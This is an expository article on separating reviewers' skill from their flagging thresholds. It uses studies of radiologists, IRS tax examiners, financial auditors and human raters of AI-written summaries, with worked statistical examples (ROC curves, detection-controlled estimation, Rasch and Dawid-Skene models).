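| | Diagnoses | Misses | Caught / false alarms if 50 patients have pneumonia | Caught / false alarms if 70 patients have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist E | 80 | 10 | 40 / 40 | 60 / 20 |
| Radiologist F | 110 | 15 | 35 / 75 | 55 / 55 |

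Whatever the true number of cases, F catches five fewer of them than E and raises 35 more false alarms. F is less skilled.

If radiologist G makes 75 diagnoses and misses 20 cases, G is also less skilled than E. Making five fewer diagnoses than E could account for at most five extra misses, but G has ten more than E. Radiologist H, with 100 diagnoses and eight misses, can't be ranked against E, because H may have the same skill and a lower threshold, or may be somewhat better or worse. The data therefore give only a partial ranking, and a downward slope would not have shown that everyone was equally skilled.

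Even this partial ranking assumes that one radiologist's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout. If E were better at recognising obvious pneumonia and F better at ruling it out in doubtful cases, the curves might cross, and neither would be more skilled overall.

Chance also limits how well the method can measure an individual radiologist's skill. The median radiologist in the study read 507 X-rays. At the average recorded miss rate of 2.2%, that radiologist would miss about 11, and luck would typically move the number up or down by about three. The evidence for differences in skill comes from thousands of radiologists together, and many comparisons between individuals would be unreliable.

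The result also matters for the "judges design", which economists often use to estimate the effect of a decision by comparing people who happened to get a strict decision-maker, such as a judge, with people who got a lenient one. The design usually assumes that all the decision-makers rank cases in the same order. Applied to this study's data, it would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with pneumonia. The data had passed the usual checks, which test whether radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often do so in every group of patients, such as old and young. Those checks missed the problem because the radiologists disagreed about which patients had pneumonia, and patients' recorded characteristics only partly reveal who has it. A company that compares strict and lenient reviewers to estimate how rejecting an AI's answers affects its customers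 could be misled in the same way.

### The size of the differences

The best-known figures from the study compare radiologists at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The diagnosis rate is 8.9% at the 10th percentile and 12.3% at the 90th, and the miss rate is 0.2% and 1.8%. These figures include two corrections, and the recorded rates look rather different:

| | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
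| Diagnosis rate, recorded | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Diagnosis rate, corrected | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Miss rate, recorded | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Miss rate, corrected | 0.2% | 1.8% |

All four rows already adjust for differences between patients. The first correction removes X-rays that had nothing to do with pneumonia, such as those for a suspected broken rib. A machine-learning model put about a third of the X-rays in this group. The second correction allows for pneumonia that began after the X-ray or was too early to show on it. Chan and colleagues estimate that 2.6% of the remaining patients with no detectable pneumonia at first received a diagnosis within the ten days.

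On the study's averages, the second correction reclassifies roughly 70% of the recorded misses as cases that no radiologist could have caught, so the level of the corrected miss rate depends heavily on an estimate. The upward slope doesn't depend heavily on that estimate, because radiologists who diagnose more leave fewer people undiagnosed and so should have slightly fewer recorded misses from pneumonia that develops later.

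### Separating skill from the threshold

To estimate how much of the variation comes from skill, the researchers needed a fuller model, in which each patient has an underlying severity and has pneumonia if it exceeds a cutoff. The radiologist sees only a noisy signal of severity. Skill is the correlation between signal and severity, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds a threshold, which depends on skill and on how much worse the radiologist considers a miss than an unnecessary diagnosis.

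The average correlation was 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Older radiologists and those who specialised more in chest X-rays tended to be more skilled. More skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones, so part of the estimated skill may be effort.

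Chan and colleagues then simulated giving every radiologist average skill while letting each keep their own view of how bad a miss is. The spread of diagnosis rates shrank by 39% and the spread of miss rates by 78%. The claim that skill explains 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes is based on these figures. When the simulation instead gave every radiologist the same view of how bad a miss is, the spread of diagnosis rates shrank by 29% and the spread of miss rates hardly changed. The percentages are reductions in standard deviation, so they need not add up to 100.

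Earlier studies of doctors' decisions tended to rule out one of the two explanations by assuming that all doctors were equally skilled or equally worried about misses. Exactly how much each explains still depends on the modelling. The first version of the paper (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) attributed 44% of the variation in decisions to skill.

### Why a less skilled reviewer may be right to flag more

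If a miss is 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 6.7), or 13%. A skilled radiologist can confidently rule it out for most healthy patients. A less skilled one can rule it out for fewer, so will put more patients above 13% and diagnose more of them, even though both use the same threshold.

In the model, the best threshold for the signal is

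τ = [ν − √(1 − α²) × z(β/(1 + β))] / α

Here α is skill, β is how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary diagnosis, and ν is the severity above which a patient has pneumonia. The function z is the one in the formula for d'. With the study's estimates of β = 6.71 and ν = 1.635, the model gives these results for radiologists who all choose their thresholds perfectly:

| Skill (α) | Diagnosis rate | Miss rate | Catch rate |
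|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 11.8% | 1.5% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 11.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.93 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% |

The least skilled radiologist makes the most diagnoses and also misses the most cases, just as in the data.

If a manager made the least skilled radiologist cut their diagnosis rate to 9.5%, to match the most skilled radiologist's, they would make about 20 fewer unnecessary diagnoses per 1,000 patients but miss 3.3 more cases of pneumonia. Each miss counts as much as 6.7 unnecessary diagnoses, so the extra misses would do as much harm as 22 unnecessary diagnoses, and patients would be slightly worse off overall.

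With these estimates, lower skill raises the best diagnosis rate only until skill falls to about 0.72. Below that, lower skill reduces it. A radiologist who learned nothing from X-rays would do best to diagnose nobody, because only about 5% of patients have pneumonia, well below the 13% risk that would justify a diagnosis. The pattern would also change if misses and false alarms were equally bad. So a manager can't identify the weakest reviewers by looking for those who flag the most.

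The harm from a uniform rule was very small in the study's own simulation. Chan and colleagues measured each policy by how far it would move outcomes from current practice towards perfect diagnosis:

| Policy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same diagnosis rate for everyone | −0.3% |
| Best threshold for each radiologist's skill | 0.4% |
| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile | 5.9% |
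| Combine the judgments of two radiologists | 35% |

The standard error on the first figure is 1.5 percentage points, so a uniform rate might help or harm slightly. It is clearer that improving skill achieves much more here than changing thresholds, which achieves very little. The 35% is an upper limit because it assumes that the two radiologists' errors are independent.

A much smaller study found a similar link between low skill and readiness to flag. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) compared six examiners who looked for malignancy in ultrasound images of a salivary gland. The two with the lowest d' (0.97 and 0.83) also had the lowest thresholds. The other four had d' values between 1.48 and 2.52. With only six people, this could easily be a coincidence, but the study measured false alarms directly, which was not possible with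 the pneumonia records.

### How far the assumptions hold

Late diagnosis is an imperfect measure of misses, because some patients with pneumonia recover without help and others go to a hospital outside the veterans' system. This would distort the comparison only if it happened more to some radiologists' patients than to others'. When the researchers repeated the analysis with veterans who got most of their care inside the system, the slope stayed clearly positive.

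The second diagnosis is also a human judgment. Colleagues might hesitate to contradict a respected radiologist. The same radiologist might also read both X-rays, and one who diagnoses pneumonia too readily would then produce more late diagnoses as well. To reduce such problems, Chan and colleagues counted misses only among patients likely to need a hospital bed, since other radiologists usually examine patients after admission. The slope was again positive.

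A diagnosis also depends on the emergency physician, who orders the X-ray, reads the radiologist's report and decides on treatment. A radiologist who sees the pneumonia but describes it unclearly will seem less skilled in this analysis. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the radiologist's effect on patients, but training in reading X-rays would not make the reports clearer.

Random assignment makes the radiologists' caseloads equally difficult, but it doesn't show how difficult they are, so the average correlation of 0.85 applies only to these radiologists reading these X-rays. The average catch rate can't be calculated from the records alone. Without the full model, the researchers could say only that between 1.5% and 7.3% of the relevant patients had pneumonia. Since the radiologists missed pneumonia in an average of 1% of these patients, they could have caught anywhere from about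 a third of the cases to 86%. The full model estimates that 5.1% of the patients had pneumonia, which gives a catch rate of 80%. Comparisons like the one between E and F hold for any pneumonia rate between 1.5% and 7.3%.

The model's precise estimates depend on the assumption that severity and signal follow a joint normal distribution. Each radiologist supplies only one point on an ROC curve, and this assumption determines the rest of the curve. Chan and colleagues varied other parts of the model. When they raised or lowered the share of irrelevant X-rays by half, skill explained between 37% and 39% of the variation in decisions, compared with 39% originally. Skill explained more of that variation than the radiologists' views on misses did in most of the alternative versions, but not all.

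The model also assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. Someone who overestimates their own skill will set the threshold too high and appear to worry less about misses than they do. When the researchers instead assumed that all radiologists mind a miss equally and let their beliefs about their own skill vary, the less skilled radiologists tended to overrate themselves. The records can't show which version is right. The difference matters because telling radiologists how accurate they are might correct a mistaken belief but would not change how much they mind a miss.

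### Using the method on AI outputs

Chan and colleagues name three conditions for using their approach elsewhere. Cases must reach decision-makers almost at random, the decisions must aim to match the facts of the case, and evidence of those facts must emerge after at least one of the possible decisions. A setting where reviewers accept or reject AI outputs could meet all three conditions, but applying the approach would require more than an ordinary log of their verdicts.

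The software would have to assign each output to a reviewer at random, or to the next one available. The log would need to keep that original assignment even if the reviewer passed the output on, because otherwise reviewers who hand their hardest cases to a colleague would look better than they are. It should also record the time, the type of task and the version of the AI system. An update can change how subtle the system's errors are, so a fair comparison should include only reviewers working on the same version. Recording details such as the length and subject of each output would allow the same kind of balance test that the researchers ran on patients.

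Every accepted output would then need the same period of follow-up, and whoever looks for errors should not know who approved it. An employer can instead have experts check a random sample of both accepted and rejected outputs, rather than wait for errors to surface as the hospitals had to. The experts would find misses among the accepted outputs and false alarms among the rejected ones. From both counts, the employer could estimate how many of all outputs were faulty, and so the catch rate, without assuming anything about the shape of the ROC curve.

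The log would also have to be large. Suppose one reviewer lets through faulty outputs in 1% of all cases and another in 1.5%. Even if every miss were later discovered, each would have to review about 4,000 outputs before the expected gap was twice its standard error. If only half of the misses were discovered, each would have to review about 8,000.

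## Tax examiners and financial auditors when the true number of errors is unknown

The pneumonia study could count missed cases because patients who got worse came back. A tax authority seldom learns what its examiners missed, because taxpayers whose evasion goes undetected in an audit have no reason to come forward. An examiner who rarely finds anything wrong may therefore be unskilled, or may have been auditing honest taxpayers.

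In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) addressed this problem with detection-controlled estimation (DCE), which models evasion and its detection together. He used data from random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). "Evasion" here covers any understatement of taxable income, deliberate or not.

### Two equations and one observed result

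The first equation describes the taxpayer:

E* = x₁β₁ + ε₁, with E = E* if E* is positive and E = 0 otherwise

E is the amount of income the taxpayer hides. The symbol x₁ represents characteristics such as income and business ownership, β₁ their weights, and ε₁ everything else that affects evasion, which the model treats as random. The second equation describes the examiner:

D* = x₂β₂ + ε₂, with D = 0 if D* is below 0, D = 1 if D* is above 1, and D = D* in between

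D is the share of hidden income that the examiner finds. The variables in x₂ include the examiner's identity and seniority. Models like the one in Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) had assumed that an examiner finds either all of the evasion on a return or none of it.

Let p be the chance that a return contains evasion, and q the chance that the examiner finds at least part of it. If the two random terms are independent, then

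P(nothing found) = (1 − p) + p(1 − q) = 1 − pq

The first term covers honest returns and the second covers complete misses. With normally distributed random terms, p = Φ(x₁β₁/σ₁) and q = Φ(x₂β₂/σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The audit results reveal only the product pq. In 1985, examiners found understated income on 64% of returns, after weighting to represent all US filers. Many combinations of p and q would produce that figure:

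| Returns with evasion (p) | Chance of finding some of it (q) | Returns where examiners find something | Chance that a return with no findings hides evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| 100% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

The last column is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The same formula appears in the IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024), because the agency still uses a version of DCE. For those years, examiners' findings implied $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax. DCE raised the estimate to $278 billion, so nearly half of the official figure is underreporting that examiners did not detect.

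### The 1982 and 1985 estimates

Feinstein analysed 2,267 tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, and estimated a separate detection effect for each examiner with at least 15 returns, of whom there were 43 in each year. Their raw detection rates, the share of their cases in which they found any evasion, ranged from 25% to above 90%.

The raw rate counts an honest return as a failure and a partial find as a complete success. It also depends on which taxpayers the examiner happened to get. Chance adds further variation, since an examiner who finds something on 60% of returns in the long run could easily score anywhere from 35% to 85% on 15 cases.

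Examiners found about half of the hidden income on average in both years, according to the model. The differences between examiners were highly statistically significant as a group, and Feinstein concluded that better training or hiring might raise audit yields substantially.

The 50% is a share of income, not of returns. Feinstein estimated that the share detected varies from return to return with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With that spread, an average examiner would find at least some of the evasion on about 98% of the returns that contain any, and all of it on about 2%. A return with no findings would then very probably be honest, and most of the undetected income would be on returns where the examiner had found some evasion. But the model uses a single bell curve to determine both how often examiners miss everything and how often they find everything. Feinstein suggests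 estimating the two separately in later models, which could change the answer considerably.

An older study provides an outside check on the average. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), auditors in a 1976 research programme worked without the documents that employers, banks and others send to the agency. When the IRS later compared the audit findings with those documents, it found that the auditors had missed $2.28 of undeclared income for every dollar they caught, which means they had found only 30% of it.

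The IRS based most of its correction factors on that study. Those factors gave an estimate of $46.2 billion for the tax lost through underreporting by individual filers in 1982, and Feinstein's model gave $47.0 billion. The match supports the model's average detection rate but not its estimates for individual examiners. In addition, the documents could reveal only income that someone else had reported.

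### How far the split depends on assumptions

The basic model assumes that evasion and detection are unrelated once its variables are accounted for. Feinstein also fitted a version to the 1982 data that let them be correlated, and the best-fitting correlation was 0.8. Examiners thus tended to find a larger share of the evasion on returns with unusually high evasion, perhaps because they noticed warning signs missing from the data and looked harder.

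In this version, the examiners' detection rates ranged from 40% to 70%, a much narrower spread than in the basic model. Some of the variation that had looked like differences in skill apparently came from differences in the returns they examined.

Even the narrower range is uncertain, because the correlated version has a worse published log-likelihood (higher is better) than the basic one, at −3,582 compared with −3,364. It should fit the same data at least as well, since the basic version is the same model with the correlation fixed at zero. The estimation may have missed the best-fitting parameter values, or the two figures may not be comparable.

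The estimates for senior examiners are unstable too. In the basic model, senior examiners found 37% of the evasion in 1982, while other examiners found 50%. In 1985, senior examiners found 52% and the others 34%. Feinstein suggests that the quality of senior examiners improved. But in the correlated version of the model, which used the same 1982 returns, senior examiners did slightly better than the others.

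Feinstein also modelled undeclared income and overstated deductions separately. His model estimated a slightly lower detection rate for overstated deductions, although tax officials generally believe these are easier to detect because they leave a paper trail. If examiners catch every overstated deduction, the estimated total for 1985 rises from $1.96 to $2.77 for each dollar found, and average detection falls from 51% to 36%.

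Another assumption is that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. Feinstein notes that this agrees with IRS "folklore" and would be worth testing. If the assumption is wrong, examiners who need less evidence to make an adjustment can appear more skilled. Suppose two examiners each check 100 returns, 70 of them with evasion, and both find it on 42. One also makes unfounded adjustments to nine honest returns and so reports 51 cases. A model that assumes no false alarms would put that examiner's detection rate at 51/70, or 73%, when it is really 60%.

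In *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, Kanaya and Taylor (2025) show how to estimate false alarms and misses together when nobody observes either, with miscarriages of justice as their example. The method needs a variable that changes how likely a case is to be truly positive but does not affect the decision-maker's error rates. The variable must range widely enough that almost every case is negative at one extreme, where positive verdicts are false alarms, and almost every case is positive at the other, where negative verdicts are misses. It would be hard to find a variable that made tax evasion nearly impossible for some people and nearly certain for others without changing how examiners treated them. Under weaker assumptions, the method gives only bounds on the error rates.

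### Variables that affect only one side

Separating p from q requires variables that affect only evasion or only detection. Feinstein put income, tax rate, age, marital status, occupation and type of business in the evasion equation only. The detection equation contained the examiner's identity and seniority and the number of extra forms attached to the return, a measure of its complexity.

Complexity was a questionable choice. The model found that examiners detected a larger share of the evasion on more complex returns, although one would expect those to be harder. Feinstein offers two explanations: examiners may try harder on a challenging return, or people with complex returns may simply evade more. Both can fit the same results:

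| | Simple returns | Complex returns |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners find something | 40% | 60% |
| If complexity affects only detection | 80% evade, examiners catch 50% of them | 80% evade, examiners catch 75% of them |
| If complexity affects only evasion | 53% evade, examiners catch 75% of them | 80% evade, examiners catch 75% of them |

The model rules out the last row by assumption because its evasion equation omits complexity. If both equations included complexity, only its combined effect could be measured.

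The examiner's identity is a better candidate. Taxpayers fill in their returns without knowing who will check them, so the examiner's identity should affect only whether errors are detected, as long as suspicious returns don't go to particular examiners. Random assignment ensured the same condition for the radiologists.

Comparing how often two tax examiners find evasion on similar returns gives the ratio of their detection rates, but not either rate itself. Suppose examiner J finds evasion on 72% of returns and examiner K on 48%. J is then 1.5 times as likely as K to detect evasion when it occurs. If J never misses an evader, 72% of taxpayers evade and K catches 67% of them. If 96% evade, J catches 75% of them and K catches 50%.

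The absolute detection rate has to come from the assumed shape of the curves for evasion and detection. Under a normal curve, the chance of evasion flattens as it approaches 100%. If the rate at which examiners find evasion stops rising among the taxpayers most likely to evade, the remaining gap below 100% can be counted as missed evasion. Feinstein shows that when both probabilities follow exponential curves, which don't flatten, the data determine only the product of their average levels. He therefore warns that absolute detection rates are less reliable than comparisons between examiners.

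Feinstein and IRS researchers discussed having outstanding examiners check a set of reference cases as a remedy. Their findings would help establish the true level of evasion, which could then be used to estimate the other examiners' detection rates. In the 1991 estimates, the best examiners had to be identified from the data, and their estimated detection rates ranged from about 75% to over 90% depending on the version of the model.

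### Evasion that even the best examiners miss

Reference cases help only if the best examiners can find the errors. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) tested this with people who later revealed what they had been hiding. From 2008 the US government cracked down on undeclared foreign bank accounts, and tens of thousands of taxpayers came forward. Some of them had already been through a random audit, which gave the researchers something close to an answer key:

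| Group of likely offshore evaders | Already audited at random | Flagged for an undeclared foreign account |
|---|---|---|
| First-time declarers of tax-haven accounts, with US addresses | 41 | Fewer than 5 |
| All first-time declarers of foreign accounts | 187 | Fewer than 5 |
| Participants in the voluntary disclosure programme | 98 | Fewer than 5 |

The groups are small, and the comparison is biased against the examiners because a taxpayer caught in an audit would have nothing left to disclose. So Guyton and colleagues also looked at the full sample of random audits, where examiners again found undeclared foreign accounts far less often than later disclosures would suggest. Among the top 0.01% of taxpayers by income, almost 7% appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders.

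Examiners also missed much of the underreported income from private businesses whose profits are taxed through their owners. In audits of individuals, they rarely examined the business's own records, and found that 4.6% of this kind of income was underreported. When the IRS audited 4,515 such businesses directly for 2003 and 2004, it found that 19.5% was underreported.

The IRS's ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns, also suggest that the random audits missed evasion. Even if every unaudited taxpayer in the top 0.01% by reported income was honest, the unpaid tax found by the ordinary audits equaled at least 1.2% of what the group owed. The random audits implied less than 0.05% for the whole group. Random selection produced a representative sample of taxpayers, but it didn't help examiners detect evasion that their procedures did not reach.

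DCE cannot correct for evasion that no examiner can find, because it estimates missed evasion from differences between examiners. In the example of J and K, suppose that 96% of taxpayers evade, but a quarter of the evaders hide only foreign accounts that no examiner can find. J catches all the other evaders, who make up 72% of taxpayers, and so appears to miss none. The model would correctly rank J above K, but it would estimate K's detection rate at 67% when it is really 50%. Similarly, if no human reviewer can recognise a certain kind of AI error, comparing reviewers will not reveal that the error exists.

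Guyton and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the information and procedures available to examiners, not to individual skill. One of the most effective tools against offshore evasion was a special court-approved summons, which the IRS can seek only if it attests that it can't detect the evasion without one. Such powers make evasion easier to detect without making examiners more skilled. The researchers also stress that their findings concern the procedures of 2006 to 2013, not random audits in general.

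The evasion that random audits miss greatly affects estimates of who evades. In random audit data alone, the top 1% of taxpayers account for 11.4% of unreported income. Adding estimates of offshore and business evasion raises that share to between 21% and 44%, depending on the assumptions.

The IRS acknowledges the problem. Its DCE-adjusted figures show taxpayers with true incomes above $1 million underreporting 4% of their income, compared with 8% to 10% for everyone else. The IRS says the high-income taxpayers' evasion may be harder to detect, they may have more legal ways to shield income, or they may be more honest.

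### Seeded errors in audit files

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts contain material misstatements, which are errors large enough to mislead investors. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in real accounts, so researchers plant errors. The experiments discussed here mostly used working papers, the files in which auditors record their tests and conclusions for more senior colleagues to review, so they measure how well auditors check other auditors' work. That is only part of finding misstatements. Reviewers in such experiments have rarely caught more than half of the planted errors.

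Researchers usually distinguish mechanical errors, such as a total that doesn't add up, from conceptual ones, such as a conclusion that the evidence does not support. In *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, seniors (experienced auditors who rank below managers) found more mechanical errors, while managers found more conceptual ones. Similarly, junior staff are better than seniors at spotting mechanical errors and worse at spotting conceptual ones.

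A difference in general ability cannot explain this reversal, because the more able group would do better on both kinds of error. A difference in readiness to raise objections cannot explain it either, if it applies equally to both kinds. Rank more likely changes what auditors know and pay attention to. The mix of errors in the test would then determine which rank looked more skilled, as with human and AI reviewers.

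Auditing expertise also turned out to be specific to an industry. Seniors and managers reviewed effectively only when the work came from the industry they specialised in. An auditor's score on seeded errors in a bank's files may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same auditor would do with a manufacturer's.

The researchers also pooled the errors that a senior and a manager had found separately. These "nominal" teams caught more mechanical errors than real teams did, but not more conceptual ones. A firm that tests only its real teams could therefore underestimate what their members can find on their own.

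Experiments can also change the reviewer's preparation while keeping the task the same. In Carrasco (2016), staff auditors assigned to carry out basic audit tasks before reviewing working papers found more of the seeded mechanical errors than staff who only reviewed. The presence of a high-ranking auditor also improved performance, probably more because of effort than knowledge.

How hard an error is to find also depends on what surrounds it. Auditors were most accurate at spotting a deliberate misstatement of earnings when management had directed them to other accounts that contained easy, distracting errors. They were unlikely to find it when those other accounts were clean, even though the misstatement was equally well hidden in both cases.

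Auditors' confidence is a poor substitute for checking their judgments against known errors. In *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005) found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors in working papers. The overconfidence did not differ between staff and seniors, or between mechanical and conceptual errors. A firm that relied on its reviewers' stated confidence would overestimate their accuracy at both ranks.

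It is hard to seed realistic errors because most of what researchers know about real accounting errors comes from the ones auditors caught. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* describes two decades of studies that relied mainly on errors recorded in working papers. Seeded errors copied from those records would be biased towards errors that are easy to catch, as the natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were.

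### What inspections of auditors can show

Regulators also examine auditors' files. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a selection of audits and reports cases in which the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support an opinion on the accounts. Such a finding concerns the quality of the work and does not show that the auditor missed an error, since the accounts may still be correct. An auditor who performed every required test may also have missed a well-hidden fraud.

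Inspection findings can show that an auditor skipped a necessary test or accepted a manager's explanation without checking it. They are much weaker evidence of which firm has more skilled auditors. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and some firms have more complicated clients, so a firm with more findings may just have harder audits. Inspectors can also miss problems, so an audit file without findings may still have some, just as a tax return may have errors that the examiner didn't find.

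Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, reveal only the errors that got past the auditor and were discovered later. The public seldom learns about misstatements that auditors caught and companies corrected before publication. Tax data, by contrast, record the errors examiners caught but not the ones they missed. An audit firm whose clients issue few restatements may have excellent auditors, clients who make few errors, or errors that nobody has found yet. To estimate a catch rate, a regulator would need the auditors' internal records of corrected misstatements and independent second audits of a random sample of accounts. Even then, the estimate would leave out errors that both audits missed.

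## Adjusting human ratings of AI summaries for severe and lenient raters

Many people who check AI outputs give scores instead of looking for particular errors, and usually nobody has an independent record of the correct scores. Companies use these ratings to train language models and to decide which version of a model is better. A low score can mean that the output was poor or that the rater was harsh. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two by adding a term for the rater's severity to the basic Rasch model:

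ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

P(k) is the chance that an output gets score k, and P(k − 1) is the chance that it gets the score just below. θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the criterion (good coverage may be harder to achieve than good grammar), and ρ (rho) is the severity of the rater. The threshold τ(k) (tau) is how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k. θ now describes the work, not the rater, so the formula has no term for the rater's ability.

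Suppose that raters L and M sort summaries into "good" and "poor" on a single criterion, so that only θ and ρ matter. Each rates one system's summaries, and both rate a further shared set:

| | Rater L | Rater M |
|---|---|---|
| System X's summaries | 80% good | not rated |
| System Y's summaries | not rated | 65% good |
| Shared summaries | 75% good | 50% good |

System X has the higher raw score. But on the shared summaries, which serve as anchor items, the log odds of a "good" rating are 1.1 for L and 0 for M, so M is 1.1 units more severe. Adding 1.1 to system Y's log odds of 0.62 gives 1.72, which means L would have called about 85% of Y's summaries good, so system Y is probably better. This shortcut treats the summaries within each set as equally good, whereas the full model estimates the quality of each one.

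### OpenAI's summarization ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied this model to ratings that OpenAI collected for its research on training models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models trained in different ways. People wrote one set, and another consisted of each article's first three sentences. The data contain 6,312 ratings, but only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters.

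Most raters had severity estimates near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One severe rater, rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale, a habit called centrality. In the version of the model used here, each rater has their own thresholds, and centrality appears as widely spaced thresholds, so the middle scores cover a wide range of quality. A single rater's estimates also varied between sources of summaries, perhaps because some estimates were based on few ratings.

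The adjustment changed the ranking. On raw averages, T5 came first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

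Differences in rater severity may not explain the whole change. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on. If so, a harsh rater would lower every system's average by a similar amount and leave the ranking much as it was. The design cannot have been fully balanced, since complete sets for 639 articles would require more than 12,000 ratings, but the paper does not show how unbalanced it was. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. Comparing results across these models is valid only under an extra assumption, such as that the raters were equally severe on average towards every source. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

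### Severity and accuracy

A severity estimate does not show whether a rater can tell good work from bad. Take 100 summaries, 40 of them faulty, and two raters who each pass 80:

| | Sound summaries passed | Faulty summaries passed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 57 of 60 | 23 of 40 | 1.5 |
| Unskilled rater | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 0 |

Suppose a lenient rater needs strong evidence before objecting, but objects mostly to faulty summaries, while an unskilled rater rejects one summary in five at random. If both rate the same summaries and reject about the same number, the many-facet model will give them about the same severity. Correcting for severity makes the lenient rater's scores more useful but does nothing for the unskilled rater's, which contain no information about quality. Their ratings differ only in which summaries they reject, and without an answer key, an analyst can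 judge those choices only by comparing them with other raters' choices.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) made that comparison systematic in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often individual doctors made mistakes in recording patients' histories when nobody knew the true answers. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the rater assigns each possible label to items in each true category. With two categories, faulty and sound, the matrix reduces to a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, which separates a rater's skill from their readiness to flag.

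The model can overrule a majority of annotators. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Because category 1 accounts for only 20% of items and the third annotator is the most accurate, the probability that the item belongs to category 1 is just 11%. Labels from a rater who flags 90% of items regardless of their true category cancel out of the calculation, but labels from a biased rater who can still tell the categories apart remain informative.

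In practice the analyst knows neither the true categories nor the matrices, and estimates both by turns. Suppose raters U, V and W each check 200 summaries, with these results:

| Who flagged the summary | Number of summaries | Chance it is faulty, by majority vote | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, V and W | 45 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| U and one other | 42 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
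| V and W only | 13 | 100% | 68% | 38% |
| U only | 13 | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| V only or W only | 42 | 0% | 13% | 10% |
| Nobody | 45 | 0% | 1% | 2% |

The calculation starts by treating the majority vote as the truth, which makes 100 summaries faulty and 100 sound. On that assumption, U caught 87% of the faulty ones with 13% false alarms, while V and W (who split the 42s evenly) each caught 79% with 21% false alarms. The next step uses these rates to reconsider each summary. For those that V and W flagged and U passed:

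if faulty: 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.041

if sound: 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.019

The chance that such a summary is faulty is 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.019), or 68%. That completes one round. In the next round, the analyst recalculates the raters' rates, counting each of these summaries as 0.68 of a faulty one and 0.32 of a sound one. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and the chance falls below 50% only in the seventh round. It settles at 38%. By then, U is estimated to catch 90% of faulty summaries and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, while V and W are each estimated to catch 70% and wrongly flag 30%.

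Analysts can estimate the raters' accuracy from how often they agree with one another. U agrees with V and with W on 66% of the summaries each, but V and W agree on only 58%. If the raters make their mistakes independently, U must be the most accurate. These agreement rates would fit equally well if every verdict were reversed, with U right 10% of the time and V and W each right 30% of the time. Analysts rule out this possibility by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

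### Adding the difficulty of the item

Dawid and Skene's model treats all faulty items as equally hard to catch. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, estimates difficulty as well:

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. GLAD multiplies the two, whereas the Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability, so in GLAD every annotator's accuracy on a very hard item approaches chance rather than zero. An annotator with an ability of 2 labels an item of easiness 1 correctly 88% of the time and one of easiness 0.25 correctly 62% of the time. For an annotator with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 53%. An annotator with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong label.

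In a simulation where half the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. In a real task of telling genuine smiles from polite ones in 160 photographs, GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a majority vote. But GLAD estimates only one ability per person, so it cannot distinguish people who miss errors from those who raise false alarms.

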